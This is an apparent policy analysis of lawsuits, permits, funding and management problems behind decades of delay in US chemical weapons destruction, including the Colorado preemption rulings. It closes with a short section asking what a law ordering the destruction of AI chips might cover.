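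Campbell found no evidence that agent had escaped from the plant or injured anyone, which defeated the claim of an imminent danger. The claim that the plant had violated its permit failed partly because the violations were in the past. RCRA allows citizens to sue anyone who "is alleged to be in violation" of a permit. In *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the Supreme Court had read the same words in the Clean Water Act to mean a continuing or recurring violation. Campbell applied that reading to Tooele, where the operators had already corrected the bomb procedure and the monitor timing.

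The dioxin claim was weaker on the evidence at trial than it had been in 1996. By the time of the trial, the plant had completed test burns with real agent, and the most toxic dioxin was below the detection limit. A toxicologist for the defendants put the results into Utah's health assessment and concluded that the original assessment had substantially overstated the risk. The plaintiffs still relied heavily on a draft EPA document from 1994.

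The evidence on PCBs was more mixed. The furnace had to destroy 99.9999 percent of them, but one of three runs in the first demonstration missed that target, and the EPA did not approve the burn. Campbell accepted that another substance had distorted the measurement, and the furnace passed a second demonstration.

The NEPA claims failed because the plaintiffs filed them too late. They had six years to challenge each of the Army's decisions to use incineration. The Army chose incineration for the whole program in February 1988 and for Tooele in August 1989, so the later deadline passed in August 1995, nine months before the plaintiffs sued. The plant had not yet burned any agent when they sued, but opponents who had waited to see whether it would receive its permits had already lost the right to challenge the choice of method.

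To get around the time limit, the plaintiffs argued that the Army had concealed information. Their main example was a 1968 accident in which thousands of sheep died near Skull Valley, Utah, after an aircraft released the nerve agent VX in a test. The Army at first denied responsibility, but it declassified its investigation in 1976, and the 1988 EIS discussed the poisoning. Campbell ruled that the Army's conduct was not active deception.

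The plaintiffs appealed again and lost again in March 2003. They argued that the permit violations were not really in the past, because an earlier version of their complaint had predicted that violations would occur. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit called this an "inventive argument" but rejected it in *Chemical Weapons Working Group, Inc. v. United States Department of Defense* (2003). The judges saw the violations as separate incidents, and saw that the operators had made improvements after each one.

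This made the plant hard to challenge in court. If the operators fixed each fault promptly, opponents could not sue over it, even if different faults kept appearing. The judges also held that the groups could not rely on possible harm to workers, because no worker at the plant was a plaintiff. That excluded some of the groups' best evidence, since most known leaks had stayed inside the building.

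### Anniston and the four-site case

Opponents of the Anniston incinerator sued in the federal court for northern Alabama in November 2002. That case was still open when the plant began burning weapons in August 2003. The last attempt to prevent the start came in a separate suit in Washington, D.C.

Twenty local, regional and national organizations, again led by the Chemical Weapons Working Group, brought the Washington case in 2003. It covered all four mainland incinerators, at Anniston, Pine Bluff, Tooele and Umatilla. The plaintiffs argued that alternatives to incineration had improved so much since the original decisions of the 1980s and 1990s that NEPA required a new study. They did not ask the court to reconsider those decisions. They sought an injunction and a declaration that the Army had broken the law.

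On 4 August 2003, the plaintiffs asked for an emergency order to keep Anniston from starting. Four days later, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson refused both the order and a preliminary injunction, according to *Chemical Weapons Working Group v. United States Department of Defense* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2009).

The two sides then negotiated, and the court agreed four times in 2005 to pause the case. By February 2006 the talks had failed. The court let the plaintiffs add new evidence, and the last written arguments arrived in March 2008. On 19 August 2009 the court ruled for the Army without a trial.

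The plaintiffs had a better argument than they'd had at Tooele in 1996. By 2003 the Army had chosen neutralization for the other four mainland sites, so it could no longer dismiss the method as unproven in general. The Army answered that the four incinerator sites held rockets, shells and other explosive weapons, which are harder to process than bulk agent. The National Research Council had found no ready alternative to incineration for the explosives and propellants, or to high heat for decontaminating metal parts.

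The 2009 opinion overstated that difference by describing the four neutralization sites as holding a single type of agent in one-ton containers. That was true of Aberdeen and Newport, but Pueblo held about 780,000 munitions. The Army's plans for Pueblo therefore supported the plaintiffs' view that neutralization could work for assembled weapons too.

It is much less clear that switching would have been faster or safer. All four incinerators had finished by January 2012, while Pueblo's main neutralization plant did not start destroying munitions until September 2016. A small explosive destruction system for problem munitions had been working at Pueblo since March 2015. Converting the incinerators would have required new designs, permits and tests while the rockets remained in storage. Even if the plaintiffs had won in August 2009, it would have been too late to change much, because Pine Bluff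 finished in 2010 and Anniston and Umatilla in 2011.

### Umatilla and the Oregon courts

At Umatilla, opponents also went to state court, where a local group called GASP sued Oregon's Environmental Quality Commission, which had approved the incinerator's hazardous-waste permit. Oregon law required the commission to find that the plant would use the best available technology, and GASP disputed that finding.

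This gave the group an argument it could not make under NEPA, which left the final choice to the Army. The Oregon rule required the state to decide whether the chosen technology was good enough, and a court could review that decision.

The litigation went through appeals and included a dispute over mercury that was decided in 2009. The plant started burning weapons in 2004 and finished in October 2011, so the lawsuits did not prevent it from operating. Oregon's regulators, not a judge, shut it down during testing in October 2002.

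### Moving weapons and waste

Two other suits challenged the transport of weapons. In 1990 the Army moved about 100,000 shells filled with nerve agent from West Germany to Johnston Atoll for destruction. Greenpeace asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the shipment, arguing that the Army needed a single EIS covering the removal from Germany, the sea voyage and the incineration. In *Greenpeace USA v. Stone* (1990), the judge refused an injunction. He held that NEPA did not apply to the movement of weapons inside West Germany, which the West German government had approved, and that the Army had assessed the voyage separately. The shells reached the atoll before the appeals court ruled, so it dismissed the appeal as moot.

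The second suit concerned waste from Newport, Indiana, where the Army neutralized VX. The process left a caustic liquid, which the Army trucked to a commercial incinerator in Port Arthur, Texas. The Sierra Club and other groups sued in Indiana in 2007 to stop the shipments, arguing, among other things, that the liquid might still contain VX. In *Sierra Club v. Gates* (2007), the judge refused a preliminary injunction. Newport finished destroying its stockpile in August 2008.

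The Newport case shows that neutralization did not end the disputes over incineration. The waste from neutralizing the agent was still burned at a plant in Texas, which gave people near the plant and along the route to it a new reason to object.

The table lists the main federal court rulings and the Utah permit ruling. It counts only court-ordered stoppages, so it leaves out the Army's voluntary pause at Tooele in 1996.

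| Dispute | Date of ruling | What the plaintiffs sought | Result | Days halted by court order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions from Germany | 1990 | Injunction against the shipment | Refused | 0 |
| Tooele | 13 August 1996 | Injunction against burning agent | Refused | 0 |
| Tooele | 6 December 1996 | Suspension during the appeal | Refused | 0 |
| Tooele | 24 March 1997 | Second injunction | Refused | 0 |
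| Tooele | 22 April 1997 | Reversal of the first refusal and revival of dismissed claims | Army won | 0 |
| Tooele, Utah permit | 1998 | Ruling that EG&G needed a permit, and a penalty | Plaintiffs won on the permit, but no penalty | 0 |
| Tooele | 14 April 2000 | Judgment after trial | Army won | 0 |
| Tooele | March 2003 | Reversal of the trial judgment | Army won | 0 |
| Anniston | 8 August 2003 | Emergency order and injunction against the start | Refused | 0 |
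| Newport waste | 2007 | Injunction against shipments to Texas | Refused | 0 |
| Four incinerator sites | 19 August 2009 | New NEPA study and an injunction | Army won | 0 |

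## How much of the delay came from lawsuits, from permits and from other causes?

Almost none of the 29-year delay came from court orders, and a modest part came from permits. Most of it came from plants destroying weapons more slowly than the Army had planned, the search for alternatives to incineration, and budget and management problems.

Roughly ten years of the delay came from extensions Congress had granted by October 1992, seven from incinerators that overran the 2004 deadline, and eleven and a half from Pueblo and Blue Grass.

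### Early delays in testing and permits

In 1988 the Army expected to finish destroying its chemical weapons by April 1997. Three years later it expected to finish in July 1999, 27 months later than first planned. GAO examined the reasons in November 1991 and found that permits were among them. The Army had allowed 16 months for each state permit, but raised that to 24 after its experience in Utah.

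Problems with equipment and testing took more time. The Army raised its allowance for testing a new plant from 12 months to between 16 and 18. On Johnston Atoll, technical and staffing problems delayed the start of the trials by 11 months, and furnace faults added several more. The expected end of the trials moved from December 1990 to March 1992, which also delayed testing at the mainland plants.

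The Johnston Atoll plant lost 900 hours to unscheduled stoppages in its first round of trials. Molten aluminum from the furnace hardened on a conveyor belt along with fiberglass residue and jammed it, which accounted for 248 of those hours. Broken furnace bolts accounted for another 120 hours, and clogged pollution-control equipment for 96.

Johnston Atoll also gives some idea of how the program might have gone without state permits or local opponents. In 1991 the Army planned to finish destroying the weapons there in March 1995, but it finished in November 2000, more than five and a half years late. The EPA's permit may have contributed, but technical and planning problems could evidently delay a plant by years.

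At Tooele, about four-fifths of the delay arose after the plant opened in August 1996, by which time Utah had approved operations and the judge had refused the first injunction. The plant started 30 months behind the Army's 1991 schedule and finished almost 13 years behind it, in January 2012 instead of April 1999.

### Slow destruction at the incinerators

The Pentagon's forecasts show the same thing. In 2001 the Pentagon replaced its 1998 schedule with a much longer one, and GAO published both in its September 2003 report.

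| Site | Change in planned start of destruction | Change in planned end of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Anniston | 7 months later | 67 months later |
| Umatilla | 18 months later | 68 months later |
| Pine Bluff | 17 months later | 50 months later |

Later starts account for 42 of the 185 months added across the three sites, or a little under a quarter. The rest came from higher estimates of the time the plants would need to destroy the weapons. The Pentagon had found that its earlier estimates relied on overly optimistic engineering assumptions. Its cost analysts also concluded that destruction was the phase most likely to run late.

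In April 2004 GAO told Congress that schedules had slipped mainly because destruction rates were lower than planned. State limits on those rates contributed, but GAO did not separate their effect from that of slow machinery and changeovers between weapons.

The revised 2001 dates were fairly realistic for Anniston, which finished four months late, and Umatilla, which finished nine months late. Tooele finished almost four years after its revised date.

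### What the $256 million in delay costs shows

According to GAO's 2003 report, delays at the incineration sites since 2001 had cost $256 million by March 2003. GAO assigned one cause to each site. The months in the table are the difference between the 2001 schedule and estimates from June 2003.

| Site | Cause | Cost | Share of total | Slip in next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine Bluff | Funding | $90 million | 35% | 6 months |
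| Tooele | Worker exposure | $75 million | 29% | None, but destruction stopped from July 2002 to March 2003 |
| Anniston | Permitting | $45 million | 18% | 12 months |
| Johnston Atoll | Funding | $26 million | 10% | 4 months, to the end of closure |
| Umatilla | Permitting | $20 million | 8% | 5 months |

Permitting accounts for $65 million (25 percent), funding for $116 million (45 percent), and the accident at Tooele for the remaining 29 percent. GAO did not list lawsuits as a cause at any site, although opponents had sued over Anniston in November 2002.

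At Tooele, a worker came into contact with nerve agent during routine maintenance. Investigators found that some safety procedures were inadequate and that staff had not followed others. The plant restarted under an improved safety plan.

The funding delays began with emergency planning in Alabama. In fiscal year 2002 the Pentagon redirected program money to buy $40.5 million of extra, unbudgeted protective equipment for the communities around Anniston. The Army took $14.9 million of this from Pine Bluff and $25.1 million from Johnston Atoll. Program officials expected the resulting delay at Pine Bluff to cost $90 million, about six times the amount cut there.

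Emergency planning also delayed Anniston. GAO listed the site's $45 million under permitting, but in its text it also blamed the dispute over local protection that kept the finished plant idle from January 2003. To settle the dispute, the Army agreed to pressurize schools and community buildings within 12 miles so that outside air could not leak in, and to arrange protection for people who could not follow emergency instructions on their own.

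Given these details, permitting probably caused between 8 and 25 percent of the total. The 8 percent figure assumes that emergency planning caused all of Anniston's $45 million. Emergency planning would then account for 63 percent, counting the money diverted from the other two sites. The range for permitting includes problems that the operators could have prevented, such as the furnace test at Anniston that a subcontractor ran incorrectly.

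Permits look more important when delay is measured in months rather than dollars. Anniston, Umatilla and Pine Bluff started a combined 23 months late, and GAO classified 17 of those months as permitting delays. But about half of Anniston's delay came from emergency planning, so a fairer figure for permitting is 11 months, or roughly half of the total.

Better management would have shortened some of these delays. GAO had warned about emergency preparations in Alabama in 1996 and again in 2001, but the Army still had not resolved the problem when the Anniston plant was ready. Program staff drafted a plan for managing such risks in June 2000, but no one approved it. Five people had held the Army's senior post for chemical weapons destruction since December 2001. GAO did not estimate how many months of delay the turnover caused.

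The $256 million is only about 1 percent of the program's estimated cost at the time and covers less than two years. The shares are useful for checking claims about permits at the incinerators, but they cannot be applied to the whole 29 years.

### The turn to neutralization

Public opposition had its largest effect through Congress. In March 1997 GAO testified that concern about incineration had led to new environmental requirements, slowed permitting and forced the Army to research other methods.

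In September 1996, a month after the judge in Utah refused to stop the Tooele incinerator, Congress created the program now called Assembled Chemical Weapons Alternatives (ACWA) to demonstrate at least two alternatives to incineration for weapons that contained explosives as well as agent. The same law imposed the temporary ban on construction spending at Pueblo, which also covered Blue Grass. PEO ACWA's *Chemical Demilitarization-Assembled Chemical Weapons Alternatives (Chem Demil-ACWA)* (2019), a status report on the two sites by the program's office, describes the law as a response to public concern.

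After the judge refused opponents of incineration a halt at Tooele, they got one from Congress at two other sites. The timing does not prove that the Tooele lawsuit influenced Congress.

The program demonstrated several methods between 1997 and 2000, according to PEO ACWA's *Program Executive Office, Assembled Chemical Weapons Alternatives Overview* (2026). The Pentagon chose neutralization for Pueblo in July 2002, with microbes to break down the waste. It chose neutralization for Blue Grass in February 2003, about six years after the search for an alternative began.

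Designing and building the plants took much longer. Pueblo's main plant opened in September 2016, 14 years after the Pentagon chose its destruction method, and Blue Grass's main plant opened in January 2020, 17 years after the choice there. Smaller units at both sites had started somewhat earlier.

Budget problems caused part of that delay. The Pentagon asked the contractors for faster ways to destroy the weapons, but their proposals cost more than it had budgeted, so both projects waited for more design work. The Pentagon also moved $147 million from the two sites to the rest of the program in its 2005 budget request. In May 2004, when the design for Pueblo was about 30 percent complete, the program manager reported that the plant's estimated lifetime cost had risen to $2.65 billion. The Pentagon suspended design work that September to look for savings, according to Defense Industry Daily's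 *Chemical Weapon Stockpile Destruction*, which also quotes a report that sharply criticized the project's management.

The two-site program's unit cost rose past the limits in the Nunn-McCurdy law in 2006, 2010 and 2017. The law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when a major program exceeds those limits.

Pueblo also had technical trouble after it opened. Safety problems and equipment failures stopped the main plant from September 2017 to June 2018. Before the shutdown, it had averaged 120 projectiles a day. In June 2018 the contractor estimated that the plant would not finish until August 2027. The program office then bought three detonation chambers, which destroy munitions in a sealed vessel, and improved the main plant. By late 2019 the plant averaged 345 projectiles a day.

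Colorado also insisted on licensing the detonation chambers as incinerators, although the EPA, Kentucky, Texas and Alabama had put such chambers in a less restrictive category. PEO ACWA expected this to limit how fast the chambers could run. Pueblo still finished in June 2023, the month PEO ACWA had forecast during the dispute, so the decision probably caused little delay.

Opposition to incineration accounts fairly directly for about six years of the delay at Pueblo and Blue Grass. It also explains some of the later trouble, because the program had to build plants around methods that the Army had not used on such weapons at full scale. But the funding cuts, the design suspension and the equipment failures were separate problems, and a better-managed program could have avoided some of them.

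Two sites that used neutralization finished before any of the mainland incinerators, Aberdeen in 2006 and Newport in 2008. After the September 2001 attacks, the Pentagon approved a faster process for both sites because it worried about keeping the agent in storage. Their work was also simpler than Pueblo's, since they held only bulk agent.

It is also unclear whether incinerators at Pueblo and Blue Grass would have finished around 2012, as the others did. Kentucky's law set conditions that an incinerator might never have met. If Congress had insisted on incineration there, the Army and the state could have spent years disputing the permit.

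### The rising cost

The program's estimated total cost rose along with the delays. The dates for 1998 and 2001 leave out Pueblo and Blue Grass, for which the Pentagon had not yet chosen a destruction method.

| Date of estimate | Total cost | Expected end of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $1.7 billion | September 1994 |
| 1988 | $3.1 billion | April 1997 |
| 1991 | $6.5 billion | July 1999 |
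| 1996 | $12.4 billion | December 2004 |
| 1998 | $15 billion | November 2005 |
| 2001 | $24 billion | May 2011 |
| October 2003 | More than $25 billion | After 2012 |

All of these figures come from GAO. *Chemical Weapons Demobilization Hurdles*, an article from about the time Pine Bluff opened in 2005, gives a higher figure, a worst case of about $35 billion, with work continuing past 2020. Both that figure and GAO's last one predate the opening of the Pueblo and Blue Grass plants, so neither is the final cost.

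Delay raised costs because the Army had to keep paying staff and contractors. An Army official told GAO in 2003 that delays cost about $10 million a month. The cost estimate for emergency preparedness alone rose from $114 million in 1988 to $1.03 billion in 1997. GAO attributed the increase mainly to the program's ten-year delay and weak financial management.

But the cost growth is not a measure of delay, because the early estimates were also too low. In 1988 the Army thought that testing all the plants would take 76 staff-years, but by 1991 it expected 639. Wages and equipment prices had also risen. New environmental and safety requirements added to the 1991 estimate, but GAO did not give a separate figure for them.

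### The plutonium shipments to South Carolina

A 2002 dispute over plutonium helps show whether the chemical weapons cases were unusual. In September 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 metric tons of surplus weapons plutonium and to try to have disposal plants running by the end of 2007. The Energy Department wanted to close its Rocky Flats site in Colorado and move six metric tons of plutonium from there to its Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

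South Carolina's governor, Jim Hodges, feared that the plutonium would never leave the state. He stalled the shipments for months while he negotiated for a binding commitment to remove it (Bleek 2002, *DOE, South Carolina Deadlocked Over Plutonium Shipments*).

On 19 April 2002 the department announced that it would store the plutonium at Savannah River for the long term and begin shipping immediately. Hodges sued on 1 May, arguing that the department had not studied long-term storage as NEPA requires. The district court ruled against him on 13 June. He then banned plutonium from the state's roads by executive order, and on 18 June the judge ordered him not to interfere with the shipments. He complied, according to the Arms Control Association's *Court Ruling Allows Plutonium Shipments to South Carolina*.

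Two days later the appeals court refused to stop the shipments while it considered his appeal. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that they could begin that Saturday. The lawsuit therefore delayed them by about nine weeks at most, close to the length of the Army's voluntary pause at Tooele in 1996.

Hodges lost the appeal on 6 August. In *Hodges v. Abraham* (2002), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit accepted that he could sue, because the state owned roads and other property near the site, but found that the department had already studied the effects of up to fifty years of storage. The court reached this result without giving the government extra leeway for national security or foreign policy.

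Budget decisions did more to disrupt the disposal plan. The Department of Energy had intended to seal some of the plutonium in glass or ceramic at a plant at Savannah River. It postponed the plant indefinitely in 2001 for lack of money and canceled it in April 2002.

The Energy Department went ahead with another plant at the site, which would have turned plutonium into reactor fuel, but later decided to abandon it. South Carolina sued, and a lower court issued an injunction requiring the government to keep building. In October 2018 the appeals court let the department stop work while the case was pending, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Court Rules Energy Department Can Stop Building MOX Plant* (2018).

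The plutonium case fits the chemical weapons record. The suit against the shipments failed quickly, while funding problems and changes of plan caused lasting delay. But it is only one case, and moving material to an existing site is much simpler than building an incinerator.

### Delay from the threat of a lawsuit

A count of court orders leaves out cases in which an agency changes its plans to avoid a ruling. In another plutonium dispute, in February 2002, a California group called Tri-Valley CAREs sued the Energy Department over a plan to ship plutonium in uncertified containers. The department dropped the plan, and an official said it wanted to move forward "rather than engage in unnecessary and costly litigation", according to Earthjustice's *Energy Department Drops Plan to Truck Plutonium in Unsafe Containers*. Earthjustice represented the group, so it had a reason to credit the lawsuit,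 but the official's statement supports its account.

The chemical weapons data cannot show how often the expectation of a lawsuit caused delay, because GAO classified delays by visible events, such as a failed test or a funding cut. If Army officials spent an extra year on a study because they expected a lawsuit, GAO might have counted the year under permitting or missed it. State regulators may also have worked more slowly on permits they expected opponents to challenge. In 1997 GAO thought that public concern might lead regulators at other sites to put off their decisions until the Pentagon had reported on alternatives to incineration.

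Preparing for a lawsuit can also save time later. Hodges lost his lawsuit within weeks, largely because the Energy Department had spent almost seven years on environmental studies before it decided to move the plutonium. Some of the delay caused by NEPA may therefore have come before the lawsuit. But the department also changed its storage plans several times during those years, so it is hard to tell how much sooner it would have decided without the studies.

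## Can a state enforce its waste law against a federal destruction order?

States can normally enforce their hazardous-waste laws at federal sites. But in 2012 the Tenth Circuit appeals court ruled that Colorado could not use its waste law to hold the Army to a schedule for destroying the mustard shells at Pueblo. Unlike the opponents of incineration, Colorado had sued to make the Army go faster.

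### Colorado's orders to the Army

The Army kept the shells in 98 earth-covered concrete bunkers, called igloos. From 1992, Colorado licensed four of them to store hazardous waste, mainly leaking weapons and contaminated protective equipment. It did not regulate the other 94 because it did not consider working shells to be waste.

Colorado changed its position after the Pentagon suspended work on the Pueblo plant. The plant's projected cost had risen from $1.5 billion to $2.6 billion, according to High Country News, and construction resumed in March 2005 on a smaller design. On 14 June 2005 the state told the depot for the first time that the usable shells were hazardous waste too, and gave it 30 days to apply for a permit. The depot's commander disagreed, but the depot applied anyway, about two weeks late, "as a matter of comity", meaning as a courtesy and without conceding the point.

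Colorado's first compliance order took effect in February 2006. The state accused the depot of storing waste without a permit and of delaying the plant. It also granted the depot interim status, which allows a site to keep storing waste while regulators review its full application. The order required the Army to finish the plant by September 2007 and destroy the weapons by 29 April 2012. But it allowed any later date that the Army put in its treatment plan, so the deadline had little force. The depot did not appeal. Its plan, filed in September 2006, gave 2020 as the completion date, and in 2007 the depot changed the date to 2021.

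Congress then set its own deadline of 31 December 2017. In June 2008 Colorado issued a second order with the same final deadline, plus interim deadlines that the state could enforce. The Defense Department said a shortage of money was slowing the work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State wants mustard gas destroyed*. This time the depot filed an administrative appeal. Colorado withdrew the order and sued in federal court on 3 September 2008.

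Colorado argued in its announcement, republished by Colorado Capitol Journal (2008), that the work would have been finished by April 2012 under the original design and that the Pentagon had lengthened the schedule to cut costs. The state had an interest in blaming the Pentagon, but the suspension of design work in 2004 supports its account.

Colorado based its suit on a rule against long-term storage. The state's regulations, like the federal ones, let a site keep certain hazardous wastes for more than a year only to build up enough for proper treatment. Nobody disputed that Pueblo already had enough. Colorado asked the court to order the Army to obey the rule and submit a plan for finishing by the end of 2017, with quarterly updates and milestones that the state would choose.

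### The district court's ruling

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Denying the Plaintiff's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2009), Judge Richard Matsch rejected the state's claim of authority. Without deciding whether a usable shell was waste, he held that the state's schedule conflicted with federal law because Congress already controlled the technology, the money and the deadline, and had banned the Army from moving the shells to another state.

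Matsch relied on the statutes that Congress had passed since Colorado's 2006 order. By his reasoning, Congress can override an existing state order by later passing a more detailed law, even if that law never mentions the order.

He also found the state's position inconsistent. Colorado claimed the storage was illegal, but it had not revoked the permit for the four igloos or the interim status of the other 94. The Army was therefore storing the weapons with the state's permission.

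### The Tenth Circuit's reasoning

The appeals court upheld the result on 5 September 2012. The judges called the case difficult because Congress had told the Army both to obey state waste law and to destroy the weapons on a federal timetable. They assumed all the weapons were hazardous waste and considered only whether the destruction mandate overrode Colorado's storage ban.

The government relied on conflict preemption. Under this doctrine, a state law gives way if nobody can obey both it and a federal law, or if it obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. The government had to prove the conflict, and judges start by assuming that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers. The Tenth Circuit reached its conclusion in four steps in *Colorado Department of Public Health and Environment v. United States* (2012).

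1. **The waiver of sovereign immunity did not prevent preemption.** The waiver puts the Army in the position of a private company, and a private company can also argue that a state rule conflicts with a federal statute. RCRA's clause allowing stricter state rules protects them only from RCRA itself, not from other federal laws.
2. **The Army could not obey the storage ban.** It had not finished the plant, and Congress had barred it from taking the shells out of Colorado. Congress had therefore implicitly required it to keep storing them.
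3. **Congress had kept control of the timetable.** It had required tests of incineration, then ordered a search for alternatives, and had extended the deadline at least six times. The judges took the number from the government's brief. They concluded that Congress wanted to keep the power to change both the process and the dates.
4. **A state that enforced the same deadline would still interfere.** The judges cited *Arizona v. United States*, an immigration case from earlier that year, in which the Supreme Court held that a state can obstruct federal law by enforcing the same goal in a different way.

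Colorado replied that it was asking the Army only to follow a schedule, not to remove the weapons immediately. The judges answered that the state could impose a schedule only if it had the power to enforce the storage ban.

Colorado argued that it could legally demand a date earlier than 2017, and the judges thought it would probably insist on 2017 even if Congress allowed more time. Congress did allow more time in 2015, and Pueblo's main plant, which opened in 2016, could not have finished by 2017. If Colorado had won, a judge might have had to decide whether to penalize the Army for missing a deadline that Congress had already extended.

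The argument about extensions is less convincing. The judges treated them as part of a "measured pace" that Congress had chosen, but Congress often extended the deadline because the program was already late. At Pueblo, part of the delay came from the Pentagon's efforts to save money, which Colorado wanted to stop. Their reasoning also makes it harder for a state to hold an agency to any date each time the agency runs late and Congress extends the deadline.

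It is unclear whether a victory for Colorado would have sped up the destruction. When the court ruled, the Army said it might need until 2019, according to CBS News' *Colorado Loses Bid To Force Destruction Of Weapons* (2012). The Army finished in June 2023. A court-ordered schedule might have made it harder for the Pentagon to move money away from Pueblo, but it would not have prevented the equipment failures that stopped the plant in 2017 and 2018.

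### Why Colorado won in 1993

Colorado had won a similar case in the same court 19 years earlier. That case concerned the Rocky Mountain Arsenal near Denver, where the Army and Shell, which leased part of the site, had put millions of gallons of liquid hazardous waste into a 93-acre basin called Basin F.

In May 1984 the EPA told the Army that its permit application for the site was inadequate. The Army never sent the EPA a revised one. That October it began a study under the Superfund law, a 1980 statute for cleaning up contaminated sites. In November it submitted the same application to Colorado, which had just taken over hazardous-waste permits from the EPA. The Army later argued that the Superfund cleanup removed the basin from the state's control. In 1989 Colorado ordered the Army not to carry out any closure plan for the basin without state approval, and the federal government sued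 to cancel the order.

In *United States v. State of Colorado* (1993), the federal government relied on a Superfund provision that bars federal courts from hearing challenges to a cleanup in progress. The Tenth Circuit ruled that Colorado was not challenging the cleanup, because the state wanted the Army to follow state law during the work, not to stop.

The judges relied heavily on two savings clauses, which Congress uses to keep a law from displacing other laws. In one, Congress preserved everyone's duties under other federal and state laws on releases of hazardous substances. In the other, it said that nothing in the Superfund law prevented states from adding their own requirements for such releases. The laws on destroying chemical weapons contained no such clauses, and in 2012 the court said this was why the earlier ruling did not help Colorado.

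| | Rocky Mountain Arsenal, 1993 | Pueblo, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law | Superfund | The destruction mandate and the 1994 ban on moving weapons |
| What Colorado wanted | State approval of the Army's plans for closing the basin | A state-enforced schedule for destroying the weapons |
| Savings clauses | Two | None |
| Could the Army obey both laws? | Yes, according to the judges | No, because it could not destroy or move the weapons in time |
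| Result | Colorado won | The Army won |

The 1993 ruling was controversial, but the Supreme Court declined to review it in 1994. Eaton objected in *Creating Confusion* that the other appeals courts had consistently refused to hear claims about Superfund sites, and warned that private parties could use the same reasoning. This criticism mainly concerned the limit on challenges to cleanups, so it does not weaken the point about savings clauses.

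### Bobrick's argument against preemption

Bobrick, the Army lawyer who complained about slow state permits, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the 2012 court. He wrote in his April 1993 thesis that the immunity waivers in environmental law "quash any good faith argument for federal preemption", so he thought the Army would need help from Congress if the states kept delaying.

He drafted an amendment that would have given the EPA the final decision on permits for the chemical weapons program. States would have kept a role, and permits already issued would have remained valid, which would have given states a reason to act before the change. A lawyer for the Senate Armed Services Committee told him that the amendment was politically infeasible and that she would advise against it even if it were feasible.

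The 2012 ruling shows that Bobrick gave the waivers too much weight, but his view was more reasonable at the time. The Tenth Circuit ruled for Colorado in the Rocky Mountain Arsenal case the month he wrote, and Congress did not ban moving the weapons between states until 1994. Bobrick was also writing mainly about permits for new incinerators, which the court did not consider in 2012.

### What the 2012 ruling left undecided

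The court ruled only that Colorado could not enforce its storage ban "under the circumstances presented here". It did not decide whether usable weapons count as waste, or whether the Army needed state permits to build and run the Pueblo plant. Near the end of the opinion, the judges wrote more broadly that federal law preempted Colorado's authority to regulate the stored weapons, but that statement was still about the stored weapons, not the plant built to destroy them.

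In practice, Colorado kept its power over the plant. The state said in a report for 2015 that its hazardous-waste program was overseeing the construction and permitting of the destruction facilities. When the Army changed its method because some shells were rustier than expected, a division of the state health department had to approve the changes, according to Colorado Politics' *Colo. officials await Army's chemical-weapons destruction plan for Pueblo depot* (2018).

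A permit requirement is easier to reconcile with a destruction mandate than a storage ban is, because the Army could apply for a permit and still destroy the weapons, even if the review took time. A state's refusal to issue a permit, or permit conditions that no plant could meet, would be harder to reconcile with the mandate.

An earlier Tenth Circuit decision, *Blue Circle Cement v. Board of County Commissioners* (1994), gives some guidance. It concerned a local ordinance that barred a cement kiln from burning hazardous waste as fuel. The court told the trial judge to examine whether the ordinance addressed a real environmental problem or was a "sham". *Preemption Litigation Strategies Under Environmental Law* (Slaughter and Auslander, 2008) quotes the court's view that a total ban on something federal law encourages will ordinarily be preempted, even if the ban is not explicit.

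Kentucky's law on chemical agent might have failed that test, because it required a technology already proven in a comparable working plant and near-perfect destruction even during malfunctions. But the state could have answered that it was protecting residents from a real danger. The Army never applied for an incinerator permit that would have tested the law.

The 2012 Pueblo ruling does not seem to have weakened state power at ordinary federal waste sites. *Colorado's Rocky Mountain Arsenal Is the Subject of Ongoing Litigation*, a summary by the law firm Taft, reports that in 2019 a federal judge let Colorado pursue a claim that the United States lacked a permit required for Basin F after its closure. The judge relied on RCRA's waiver of immunity. The case involved no order to destroy weapons, so it does not show how another court would apply the Pueblo ruling to a new destruction mandate.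 The Tenth Circuit's decisions also bind federal courts in only six states, and judges elsewhere could disagree.

### How the wording of a mandate affects state law

The two Colorado cases suggest that a state's ability to enforce its waste law depends largely on how Congress writes the mandate. If Congress orders an agency to destroy certain items by a certain date but leaves the site and method open, the agency can choose ones that comply with state rules, and a judge would have less reason to find a conflict. If Congress also fixes the place and method, as it did at Pueblo, a judge is more likely to find that state rules conflict with the mandate and can't be enforced.

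A savings clause would preserve much more state authority, but Congress could write it narrowly. For example, it could keep state permits for treatment plants but exempt the items from storage limits until a plant is ready. If Congress wanted states to help enforce the deadline, it would need to say so, because the court in the Pueblo case did not let the state enforce a deadline even when the state chose the same date as Congress.

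Congress cannot count on states to exempt treaty-mandated destruction from their waste laws. Colorado's siting law for hazardous-waste incinerators once exempted plants that destroyed obsolete chemical munitions under a treaty. By March 1993, two months after the United States signed the CWC, both houses of the state legislature had voted to remove the exemption, according to Bobrick.

Congress could also leave the question to the courts, but they may take too long to decide it. At Pueblo, the appeals court ruled more than seven years after Colorado's first letter about the usable shells, though the Army kept building during the dispute. A treaty deadline of only a few years could pass before the courts decided which law applied.

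## What would an AI chip destruction law require to be destroyed?

As of early October 2026, no country appears to have enacted or introduced a law ordering the destruction of AI chips. The most detailed treaty proposal would keep most chips running in monitored buildings. It would require the chips to be destroyed when they wore out, and could require it if a country broke or left the agreement.

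In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the US bill closest to an AI chip destruction law. It would ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules. The agency would also "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence", according to the sponsors' summary (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The summary does not mention chips, and a company could arguably destroy an AI system by deleting its software.

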